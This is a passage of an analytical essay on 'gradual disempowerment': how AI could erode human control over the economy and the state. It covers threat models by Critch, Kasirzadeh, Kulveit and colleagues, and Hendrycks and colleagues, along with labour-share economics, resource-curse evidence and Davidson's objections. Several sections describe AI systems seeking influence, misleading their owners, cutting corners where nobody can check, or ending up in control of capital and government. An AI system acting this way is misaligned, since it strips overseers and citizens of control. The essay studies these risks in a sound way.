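How far this would go depends on how much supervision slows a company's growth. A company that grows 0.1% more slowly because it consults its owners can probably survive for a long time, but one that grows at half the speed of its rivals cannot. Critch's post does not estimate the slowdown. In a 2024 statement that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, most likely with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. This is one researcher's judgement, and most slow-takeover scenarios do not go that far.

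### Damage that builds up until something breaks

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University contrasts two ways AI could lead to extinction or to a decline from which humanity never recovers. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes a sudden, overwhelming event. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger makes it collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

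Her "perfect storm MISTER" scenario takes place in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement:

- **Manipulation:** AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it as the person reacts, until reasoned public debate is almost impossible.
- **Insecurity:** Criminals break into household devices such as refrigerators and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small laboratories with little expertise design deadlier pathogens. People can no longer tell whether a message really comes from a friend.
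- **Surveillance and loss of trust:** Democracies adopt monitoring methods once associated with dictatorships, and people change their behaviour because somebody might be watching.
- **Economic destabilization:** Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, each with its own technology and finance.
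- **Rights infringement:** AI systems profile people unfairly, often with nobody accountable, and many people stop voicing dissent.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

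Kasirzadeh divides the process into stages. First, several AI systems cause local disturbances, which spread through connected parts of society and make each other worse. Society then gradually loses its ability to correct itself, until a modest shock pushes it over a threshold. In her decisive scenario, by contrast, one system can reach every important part of society at once.

In Kasirzadeh's perfect storm scenario, nobody ends up in control, because the institutions through which anyone could exercise control have broken down. Those institutions keep working under gradual disempowerment, so monitoring for signs of their collapse could miss gradual disempowerment.

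Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but because most economies recovered within a few years, it is weak evidence that the damage would be permanent. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and replies that the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. She says researchers still need to test the hypothesis with simulations.

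### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICML accepted a version that year. They present their work as continuing that of Alexander, Christiano, Critch and Kasirzadeh. Those earlier writers mostly told a story and drew lessons from it, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* sets out its argument as six claims. Each claim is listed below, followed by a comment on the evidence.

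1. *Large systems such as governments and economies mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees this.* This is an empirical claim about the present. It does not mean that the systems are just, or that they satisfy everyone, and people will disagree about how well they do.
2. *People keep these systems aligned in two ways.* One is deliberate, such as voting or choosing what to buy, and the other is implicit alignment. This is also empirical. It is hard to measure how much implicit alignment contributes, because, as the paper notes, nobody has ever seen a society without it.
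3. *If the systems come to need people less, people will have less influence over them, and the results may drift away from what people want.* This is an empirical prediction. Researchers can look for evidence in partial cases, such as rentier states.
4. *Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.* This prediction is the easiest to test now, because many companies already use AI to increase sales or hold people's attention. It closely resembles Christiano's argument about measurable goals.
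5. *The systems affect each other, so a problem in one can make the others worse.* A company can use its profits to lobby for rules that bring it more profit. Such cases are well documented. The open empirical question is whether they outweigh the cases in which one system corrects another.
6. *If the systems drift far enough, especially together, people will probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may even be unable to keep themselves alive.* This is a forecast, and no observation available today could settle it. The paper adds that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe, which is partly a value judgement. Hardly anyone would dispute it if people were starving, but a handoverist might dispute it if they were comfortable.

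The paper states its last claim more confidently than the claims leading up to it. It says that results "might" drift, that AI "may" pursue bad incentives and that problems "can" spread, and then concludes that disempowerment is likely. A series of possibilities does not by itself make the outcome probable, and the paper does not estimate the probability of each step.

The conclusion also requires two premises that the six claims don't cover. The first is that institutions will come to need people less. The claims only describe what would happen if they did, so the paper argues for this premise separately, from the incentives facing companies, states and the people who make and consume culture. The second is that the loss would be permanent. Here Kulveit and colleagues draw on history. Even the worst governments of the past depended on people, so people kept some influence, and a system that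 failed to meet their basic needs eventually collapsed. Machines that can do people's work would remove this limit.

Two months later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on national security, presented the same idea in a short passage on the "erosion of control". It argues that once AI-run operations set the pace of business, companies need more AI just to keep up, and people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Switching the systems off would become as disruptive as shutting down the power grid, and an army that gave up its AI would be no match for one that kept it. The paper nevertheless advises states to adopt AI weapons and to integrate AI carefully into military command because rivals will do so, and this advice is itself an example of the pressure the paper describes.

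### Five assumptions

These scenarios rest on some combination of five assumptions. None of the writers lists them in this form, so some of the table's entries are debatable. "In part" means the scenario needs only a weaker version of the assumption. For example, Christiano's argument about measurement requires machines that are better than people at steering society, but it would hold even if people still did most of the nursing and cooking. In the passage by Hendrycks and colleagues, people might organize well and still find that they would lose too much by stopping. Alexander's closed loop of companies has to sustain itself but not accelerate, and it would be just as pointless if people could later break it up.

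| Scenario | Machines can replace people in nearly every role | Competition punishes those who refuse | Positive feedback outweighs negative | People do not organize effective resistance | The loss cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascended economy (Alexander) | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes | No |
| Measurable goals (Christiano) | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Influence-seeking systems (Christiano) | In part | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
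| Production web (Critch) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accumulated damage (Kasirzadeh) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Erosion of control (Hendrycks and colleagues) | In part | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |

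## How human work and ownership could lose economic weight

Most people influence what an economy produces by earning wages and spending them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that workers have received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up around 70%. They give the example of a cup of coffee, which farmers, shippers and baristas supply because customers can pay for it, mostly with money they earn by working.

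Kulveit and colleagues think AI could break this circle, beginning with paid work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into work the machines could not do. A calculator, for example, still needs someone to decide what to calculate. If AI can decide that too, people have fewer jobs to move into, and the money that used to pay wages goes to whoever owns the machines. Household spending then has less influence on what gets produced. If coffee drinkers lose half their income while data-centre operators double theirs, builders and power companies will focus more on data centres. Finally, the owners let AI systems choose suppliers, staff and investments, and shoppers let them choose products, so people no longer do most of the work or decide what it is for.

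Competition drives the first and last of these changes, as it does in Critch's production web. A firm that wants another hundred experienced tax advisers has to wait years for people to learn the job. A rival whose AI system does the same work only has to rent more computers, so investors will prefer the rival.

People may also stop learning a job before machines can do it. Suppose a translation course costs £60,000, including lost wages, and raises a graduate's pay by £10,000 a year. The course takes six years to pay for itself, so a student who expects machines to take over in five years will not enrol. If enough students think this way, firms will run short of translators and buy software instead, even if human translators would have stayed competitive for longer than the students expected. The shortage also lets the remaining translators charge more, which could attract new students,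 but only if they expect the higher pay to last.

### Machines as substitutes or complements

Whether more machines shrink the workers' share of income depends mainly on how easily machines can replace people. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written here as s. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond with 20% more machines per worker, s is 2. Machines and people are substitutes when s is above 1 and complements, like hammers and hands, when it is below 1.

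A standard formula for output, the constant-elasticity production function, is

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s.

Y is output, K is the amount of capital (machines, buildings and software), L is the amount of labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. In a competitive market, firms pay each worker what one more worker would add to output, and they pay for machines in the same way. That gives a wage of (1 − a)(Y/L)^(1−r) and a return on each unit of capital of a(Y/K)^(1−r). Multiplying the first by L and the second by K, then dividing, gives

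labour income ÷ capital income = ((1 − a)/a) × (L/K)^r.

Let a be 0.4 and let capital per worker rise from 1 to 100. The ratio is initially 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so workers get 60% of income. If s is 2, then r is 0.5 and (1/100)^0.5 is 0.1, so the ratio drops to 0.15 and the labour share to about 13%. If s is 0.5, then r is −1 and the ratio rises to 150, which gives workers about 99%. The table also shows the amounts that workers and owners receive, with one unit of labour throughout.

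| Capital per worker | Output | Wage | Income of capital owners | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 100, with s = 0.5 | 1.66 | 1.64 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 100, with s = 1 | 6.31 | 3.79 | 2.52 | 60% |
| 100, with s = 2 | 21.16 | 2.76 | 18.40 | 13% |

The same hundredfold increase in machines can therefore leave workers with almost all of the income or very little of it. When s is 0.5, extra machines are like extra hammers for a worker who can't use a hundred at once, so they earn their owners almost nothing. When s is 2, the extra machines are useful even without more workers, and their owners collect most of the gain.

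Pay can rise even as the labour share falls. With s at 2, the wage is more than four times its starting level, and higher than it would be with s at 0.5. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar result with a more detailed model. There, AI reduces the labour share whenever the elasticity is above 1, but lowers wages only above a second threshold, which is higher than existing estimates of the elasticity. Between the two thresholds, workers would face relative disempowerment while their pay rose.

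Most past evidence suggests that capital and labour are complements. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy. But these estimates describe tools that needed people to operate them, so they are weak evidence about machines that could run and repair themselves.

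### Why wages could rise before they collapse

In the formula above, adding machines never lowers the wage, whatever the value of s. Wages can fall only if machines also become able to do new kinds of work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models machines gaining these new abilities. It divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine would need to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain threshold, which rises each year.

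In this model, automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, which increases the value of the tasks that only people can do. It also lowers wages by pushing people out of the automated tasks and into the remaining ones. Higher profits then pay for more machines, and a larger stock of machines makes human work scarce again. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

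Workers lose out from automation when there are too few machines to do all the tasks that machines can do. Suppose machines can do 90% of tasks and people have to do the other 10%. The tasks are complements, so output depends on doing them in balance, and it takes nine units of capital per worker to keep everyone in work that only people can do. With less capital, some people end up doing work that machines could also do, and everyone's wage falls to the return on a unit of capital. Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital per worker. If that stock never grew, wages would fall to this level once machines could do about 82% of tasks.

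They simulated four futures, two of which end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task a person can.

| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Wages grow roughly in step with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
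| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The paper's starting values imply that wages after a collapse would be about 36% of their original level, while the economy would eventually grow by 18% a year. The baseline AGI scenario also begins with a few years of rising wages, so such a rise would be poor evidence that workers were safe. The simulations are not forecasts. Korinek and Suh took the 5-year and 20-year deadlines from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, and the model does not test whether he was right.

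In one extension of their model, Korinek and Suh assume that production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals. Growth in capital then eventually stalls, and automation always outpaces it. When they gave minerals 10% of the weight in production, wages peaked after about 10 years even under business as usual. They also consider that societies might reserve some work for people even when machines could do it, such as the work of priests and judges. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs," as they call them, would keep wages growing after full automation became technically possible.

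### Tasks that slow everything down

How quickly any of this happens depends on the work that machines still cannot do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat such tasks as weak links that limit the whole economy. They consider a case in which machines do all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, infinitely well and at no extra cost. With their preferred elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.3, GDP would rise by less than a fifth, because the other two-thirds of the work would limit output. The result is very sensitive to this elasticity, since GDP would rise by half at 0.5 and more than triple at 0.75.

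The paper's full model also lets machines speed up research, which leads to better machines. If machines keep improving at the rate seen across American private business, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be if growth did not speed up at all. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. The paper describes itself as preliminary. It uses ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms had automated in each period, and calls that step "heroic".

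The model has three possible outcomes for workers. If machines eventually do every task, all income goes to capital. If people always have to do 3% of the tasks, nearly all income eventually goes to labour, because machines make everything else so cheap. In the intermediate case, the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and a little over a third of income goes to capital. If machines improve at the ordinary business rate, economic growth looks almost the same in all three cases for the next 75 years, so an observer in 2060 could not tell from growth alone which outcome was coming.

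*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers a more specific bottleneck, physical work, which it assumes machines take over long after office work. Moravec's paradox is that many things people find easy, such as walking over rough ground, are hard for machines. In the paper's numerical example, the labour share settles near 50% for decades, then falls to zero by year 100. Electricians and nurses would keep their bargaining power for most of that period, but accountants might not.

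Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that machines will in time take over all bottleneck work, meaning work that the economy needs in order to grow, such as producing energy or food. He assumes that enough computing power can eventually do any task, including therapy, and that computing power keeps growing. People may keep other work, such as crafts or hospitality, but their wages cannot exceed the cost of having a computer do it instead. Wages stay above zero and on average end up higher than before AGI, but labour's share of income falls towards zero because the economy keeps growing and wages do not.

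Restrepo's own figures suggest that this could take a long time. He cites estimates that all the world's computers perform about 10^21 operations a second and that one human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18. On those numbers, computing power would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion brains. Restrepo disagrees with Jones and Tonetti less about the mathematics than about whether some essential task will always need a person. Historical data can't settle that question. A law could create such a task, for example by requiring human judges, but only while legislators kept the law in force.

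People outside economics often expect the bottlenecks to end much sooner. The blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously each takes weak links. Even temporary bottlenecks matter for a slow takeover because they prolong implicit alignment.

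### People would still own the machines

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, made the strongest objection to the economic argument. He argues that even if wages disappeared completely, people would still own the companies, land and data centres, so the income would go to them. They could hire AI systems to invest it as well as any machine could. If AI systems earned wages, competition would probably keep those wages low, because anyone with computing power can make more copies of an AI worker. And if AI systems became rich anyway, governments could tax their income at over 50% and distribute the proceeds.

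Davidson accepts that a small number of people would own most of the capital, but he argues that this would concentrate power without disempowering humanity as a whole. Competition also doesn't obviously force owners to give up their property. An owner who lets an obedient AI system run the business unsupervised can move as fast as any rival and still collect the profits.

This objection seriously weakens the claim that falling wages alone would leave all humans powerless, but it is much less comforting to people who live on a salary. Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Patel, who hosts a podcast, report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% hold no stocks. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income before redistribution,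 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded stocks.

Poorer people also tend to own capital that would gain less from AI. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, mostly their own homes. A cheap house in Kansas City does not help to build robots, and the very rich are unlikely to bid for it. The shares that would gain most belong largely to people who are already wealthy.

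Index funds, which savers now use to buy a slice of the whole economy, may not solve this problem. They hold companies that already trade on a stock exchange, but during a rapid technological change, much of the growth may come from firms that are still private or don't exist yet. Trammell and Patel note that ordinary American pension accounts could not invest directly in the AI company xAI, while the sultan of Oman could. They report that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Barriers to investing in private firms favour rich people over poor ones, but they also keep out AI systems, so they do not explain how machines would end up owning everything.

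### Would the inequality keep growing?

Trammell and Patel borrow their larger argument from Thomas Piketty, the French economist who claimed in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because when the rich built more factories, they competed for the same workers, which raised wages and lowered returns. Full automation would remove this correction, since new machines would not need more workers. Most income would eventually go to the families who started out richest and saved the most, and the differences would compound.

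Even if everyone saved the same share of income and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would suffer as well. They have been catching up by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive, which would not help much if factories no longer needed workers.

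Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a rising capital share need not approach 100%. Investors stop adding machines once the return no longer covers wear, obsolescence and the reward they want for waiting, perhaps 3% to 5% a year. For capital to take all income through accumulation, returns would have to stay above that level forever, however many machines there were. Land or energy might run short first. Fast progress also makes last year's equipment obsolete, so owners need a higher return just to break even. Albrecht finds it plausible that capital's share could rise to 60% or 70% and then stop, and he calls the case in which labour gets nothing a "knife-edge".

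Albrecht is right that easy substitution does not by itself push labor's share of income to zero, and Trammell and Patel move rather quickly from one to the other. But even a capital share of 70%, with stock ownership distributed as it is now, would shift a great deal of influence from employees to shareholders. Albrecht also sets aside differences in who owns capital, the main subject of Trammell and Patel's essay.

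The disagreement matters most for policy. Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. Albrecht replies that such a tax would hurt workers during the transition. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they will fund fewer machines, and people whose work still depends on machines will earn less. Both sides could be right, Albrecht about the transition and Trammell and Patel about the period after full automation, when there would be few wages left to protect.

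A capital tax would also need international agreement. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. At a 5% return, the lower-tax country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the higher-tax one after about a decade. At a 100% return, which might be possible with self-replicating factories, this would take a year. Trammell and Patel consider taxing land and minerals instead, because these cannot move abroad, but they currently bring in only about 5% of the world's income.

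### Owners who do not decide

The developments described so far leave some people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion that all humans lose influence requires owners to lose control too. They argue that AI systems may work too fast, and on too large a scale, for owners to follow what happens to their money. AI systems could run a billionaire's holdings in her name, much as Britain's tax office collects revenue in the name of His Majesty, who has almost no say in how the government spends it.

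The comparison with English kings is imperfect, because they did not lose their powers simply by delegating them. One was executed after losing a civil war, and Parliament replaced another. Davidson also doubts that the handful of people who control the largest companies would gradually lose their influence if honest AI advisers could warn them. A billionaire whose AI systems obey her can still choose to have them sell her data centres and build parks, though she will then grow poorer relative to rivals who do not. Her position is much weaker if the systems mislead her, or if she can no longer judge whether their advice serves her. So the argument that everyone would lose power depends on some failure of alignment, or on owners who stop wanting to use their power.

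Ownership also depends on enforcement. Workers who lose their savings can still earn wages, but people who live entirely on investments have no other income if a government seizes those investments or a court refuses to protect them. Replacing wages with dividends or public payments therefore makes people more dependent on the state, which may also need them less.

AI systems could also come to hold property. Scott Alexander's essay on automated companies describes businesses with no human involved at any stage, and Kulveit and colleagues mention systems that effectively own themselves. Davidson sees no competitive reason for AI systems to own property, since an obedient system earns just as much for a human owner. Legislators might still grant them property rights out of sympathy, or owners might leave them money.

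Trusts could let AI systems control capital without such rights. Rich families already set up trusts that support their descendants but keep them from spending the money quickly, and Trammell and Patel expect more of this in an automated economy. They also note that American foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets each year, which would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher. If AI systems managed such funds under instructions from long-dead founders, they could control a growing share of the world's capital without owning any of it. Courts and legislatures could still rewrite the terms if they remained willing to overrule the managers.

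## How states could stop depending on their citizens, and who would rule

Dividends, capital taxes and courts that overrule trustees require a state willing to act for people who no longer earn a wage. Because governments have needed their citizens, they have so far had selfish reasons to look after them. AI could weaken those reasons, and who gains power as a result depends on who controls the machines.

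### What rulers needed from people

Suppose a king wants to fight a war. He needs money, which his subjects can hide, and soldiers, who can desert. He can use force, but collectors and guards cost money too. If 95 out of 100 households pay their tax voluntarily, his collectors have five to chase. If only half pay, he needs ten times as many collectors. It may be cheaper to let the taxpayers send representatives, who approve the tax and attach conditions to it.

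The political scientist Michael Ross (2001) reports in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* that scholars have traced demands for representation in early modern England and France to the sovereign's attempts to raise taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly for a broader version of this argument, in which a state that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. They also cite the political scientist Margaret Levi, who argued that even basic tasks such as collecting taxes depend on most people complying without constant coercion.

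But being useful to a ruler has never been enough to win rights. Enslaved workers on sugar plantations produced the entire crop and had none. People gain leverage only if they can withhold what the ruler needs, and usually only if many of them do so together. Ross also quotes a dissenter, John Waterbury, who found that harsh taxation in the Middle East had caused revolts but little pressure for democracy. So the bargain explains why rulers sometimes found it worthwhile to concede rights, but it doesn't predict that they will. Similarly, a state that stopped needing its people would lose less by taking away their rights, but it would not have to do so.

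### What happens when machines do it instead

A general strike would ruin the budget of a government that collects most of its money from taxes on wages and household spending. Such a government also recovers part of what it spends on universities by taxing graduates' salaries. If twenty years later it collected nearly all its revenue from companies that run AI systems, a strike would cost it very little, and it would recover almost none of its university spending.

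But the government now relies on the owners of a few companies, who can threaten to move abroad or stop investing. Unless it takes over the companies, these owners gain much of the leverage that taxpayers used to have.

If the government then supports its citizens out of AI profits, they come to depend on it instead, which Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden. A ministry that pays everyone's income could cut off a town that votes against the government, and the town would no longer have taxes to withhold in response.

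Security forces limit what a government can do to its citizens. Their families and neighbours are among those citizens, so a government that treats the population very badly risks losing its own army. They can also refuse an order. A president who wants to clear protesters from a square by gunfire needs a few hundred people who are willing to shoot, and he can't be sure they will obey until he gives the order. With armed drones, he may need only one operator. AI surveillance could also identify the organisers before anyone reaches the square, so he might never need to give the order.

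Civil servants have a less visible form of the same power. A clerk can accept a late form from a sick claimant, an inspector can leak a memo, and a whole department can carry out a cruel policy so slowly that the minister gives up. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if the government controls them successfully, would not take bribes, build their own power bases or challenge orders on grounds of conscience. Voters would welcome an end to bribery but might regret losing officials who object to cruel orders, and a government that buys such a system would get all three changes together.

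If AI systems draft statutes, advise on what they mean and help decide cases, the law may also grow too complicated for anyone to follow without an AI system of their own. Elections would still take place, but the politicians who win them might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the current law is, and then approve the answers.

Governments have good reasons to take each of these steps. Automated administration is cheaper and faster, and a country that keeps human soldiers may lose to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect the early results to look like good government, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services.

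The steps would probably come at different times, which gives people more protection than one would expect from the argument. If machines can do office work long before they can do physical work, a government could stop needing clerks and taxpayers while still depending on its police. Many oil-rich dictatorships have been in roughly that position, so they are a useful but partial test.

### What oil has done to governments

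Oil produces *rents*, meaning income well above what it costs to extract, so a small workforce can supply most of a government's budget. Oil sales have at times provided more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and Libya. If the bargain over taxes matters, such governments should be less democratic than others.

Ross tested this with data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Earlier scholars had mostly studied the Middle East, where nearly every government was authoritarian, so they could not separate the effect of oil from that of religion or colonial history. Ross found that oil exports were associated with authoritarian rule in other regions too, and that exports of other minerals had a similar effect but exports of farm products did not. He had expected this difference because farming employs many people, and the money usually goes to them or to private traders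 before it reaches the state.

He considered three explanations, each of which has a counterpart in the argument about AI. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people have less reason to demand a say. They can also pay for stronger security forces. And growth from oil may not bring the social and cultural changes that tend to produce democracy.

Haber and Menaldo challenged this finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Saudi Arabia and Sweden differ in many ways besides oil, and some lasting difference between countries might explain both their reliance on oil and their politics. Haber and Menaldo therefore built a data set that began in 1800 and followed each country over time. In effect, they compared Venezuela when it relied heavily on oil with Venezuela when it did not.

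They looked at 53 countries that relied on natural resources. Only eight tended to become less democratic as resource income rose, while 19 tended to become more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. Their statistical tests on up to 163 countries did not find a resource curse either, and one suggested that oil might even help democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reached a different conclusion from the same data. They objected first that Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country comparison had no control group. A drug may be harmful even if patients slowly improve while taking it, because patients who don't take it may improve faster. Oil countries became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil moved much further toward democracy in the same period.

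Their second objection was that researchers could not learn anything about oil from most of those two centuries. Until 1918, no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person a year, in 2007 prices. Only four did in 1949, but 49 did by 2006. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies also kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

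Andersen and Ross found an oil curse when they allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers, non-producers were five times as likely as producers to become democracies.

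The effect on a country's overall level of democracy is much smaller. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, about $2,600 of extra oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 100, by one point over five years if the change began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Within oil-producing countries after 1984, oil explained about 3% of the variation in scores. The choice of date therefore matters. They had a reason for theirs, since most of the nationalisations took place shortly before, but they say they cannot prove the nationalisations were the cause.

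Ross later reviewed the wider literature in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. The most important limit for the argument about AI, which Andersen and Ross mention in a footnote, is that other studies find that oil helps keep dictatorships in place but has no average effect on countries that are already democracies. The evidence from oil therefore gives much stronger support to the fear that AI income would help existing dictators than to the fear that it would turn a democracy such as Denmark into a dictatorship.

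### Norway

Norway is the usual example of a democracy that survived an oil boom. In the mid-1990s its fuel exports were worth about 13% of its economy, more than twice the share in Indonesia, which was then a dictatorship. But when drillers found large amounts of oil in 1969, Norwegians had been voting for generations and already had courts, parties and a professional civil service.

*Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug, 2005) describes how Norway used these institutions to bring its oil under political control. The state took a large part in production and wrote tax rules that guaranteed it a high share of the income. It later put much of the money into a fund to keep governments from simply spending a windfall before the next election.

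Success was not guaranteed. *Public brainpower critical for managing natural resources*, a research summary from the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI), reports that powerful people in the security sector influenced the early oil years, when developments seemed in some ways to be heading toward corruption. The researchers saw striking similarities with Russia. They say open public debate plays a large role in managing natural resources well, along with competent, honest officials and an absence of populism.

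States have good reason to settle taxation and oversight of AI early. Norway's parliament could decide who would receive the oil money because it already had the authority to do so when the money arrived. A country that waits until a few AI companies supply most of its budget would have to negotiate with those companies from a weaker position.

But Norway still needed its people during the oil boom, unlike a fully automated state. Norwegians still worked, paid income tax and served in the army, and the officials who resisted corruption were human. Norway's experience shows that good institutions can survive a new source of income, but not whether they would survive if machines also replaced the people who run them.

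### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied the comparison to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from April 2025. They argue that once artificial general intelligence can do people's work, powerful states and companies will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, just as oil-rich governments neglect citizens whose work they don't tax. A company that needs talented staff has to pay them well, but it can stop doing so once it can rent AI by the hour instead.

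Drago and Laine expect the process to start inside companies with what they call "pyramid replacement", in which firms first stop hiring junior staff and then lay off people at successively higher levels. They also warn that existing power structures could become permanent. An ambitious person without money can now rise by being good at something, but that would no longer work if machines were better at everything.

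The comparison with oil is useful, but it fails in several places. Some of the differences make AI look more dangerous than oil, and others less.

The profits from AI may not go to the state. Oil is fixed in a country's territory, and Andersen and Ross found that it began to hinder democracy only when governments captured the income. Private companies own most advanced AI, and they can put some of their data centres wherever taxes are low. A government that hosts them may be in a similar position to Iraq's in the 1950s, when foreign companies took much of the oil profit. In that case, the companies' owners would gain the most power, and most countries would get neither income nor control.

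Oil also replaces much less than AI could. A ruler who lives on oil revenue still needs people to police the streets and must keep his soldiers loyal. He also sells to foreign customers whose economies run on human work. If AI replaced workers everywhere, no such economies would remain, and the evidence from oil would understate the danger.

Many oil states spend lavishly on their citizens, and Qatar's are among the richest people in the world. In Ross's own account, governments use this spending to buy off demands for democracy. Such cases support a prediction of relative disempowerment better than one of neglect. But rulers spend this money partly because unrest is dangerous to them. If automated police made unrest harmless, the payments would depend on the rulers' goodwill, although by then they might also cost only a tiny fraction of national income.

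Finally, citizens could use AI too. Unlike oil, an AI assistant might help them audit a ministry or organise a boycott. How much this helps depends on whether people can choose an assistant that works for them, since one supplied by the ministry may be less likely to find the ministry's mistakes.

### A few rulers, or none

Davidson accepts that states might stop serving most of their citizens, but he objects, as he does about the economy, that power would pass to a few people rather than away from everyone. Two countries, the United States and China, and a small number of companies lead the development of AI, so perhaps a few dozen people direct it. He argues that once honest AI advisers had warned these people, they would surely want to keep control, and that they are few enough to make a deal.

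Davidson compares their situation to a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two leaders can each supervise their AI systems closely or let them act freely. If both supervise, each gets 3 points a year. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one does, that leader gets nothing and the other gets 5. In a single year, not supervising is the better choice whatever the other leader does. But suppose that each year there is a 90% chance of another, and that once either leader stops supervising, neither supervises in later years. Each leader then does better to keep supervising as long as the other does, with an expected total of 30 points, against 14 for stopping at once.

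If the chance of another year is only 20%, the totals are 3.75 and 5.25, and a leader does better by letting go immediately. So Davidson's optimism depends on the leaders expecting to face each other again. A lead in AI that let one side win permanently would remove that expectation. Davidson himself mentions another obstacle, that each country's AI would have to check that the other's will keep its promises. This might require access to all of the other AI's code and training data, which neither country would want to give a rival's AI.

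Davidson thinks there are coherent scenarios in which every human loses power even though people have solved the technical alignment problem. He guesses that they are about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He describes his notes as very rough, based on a couple of days' reading and thinking, and he does not calculate the figure, so it is best read as a ranking of his worries.

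### Can AI stay half aligned?

Davidson argues that the gradual story is most distinctive when AI systems don't plot against anyone but cut corners wherever nobody can check. He doubts that this situation would last.

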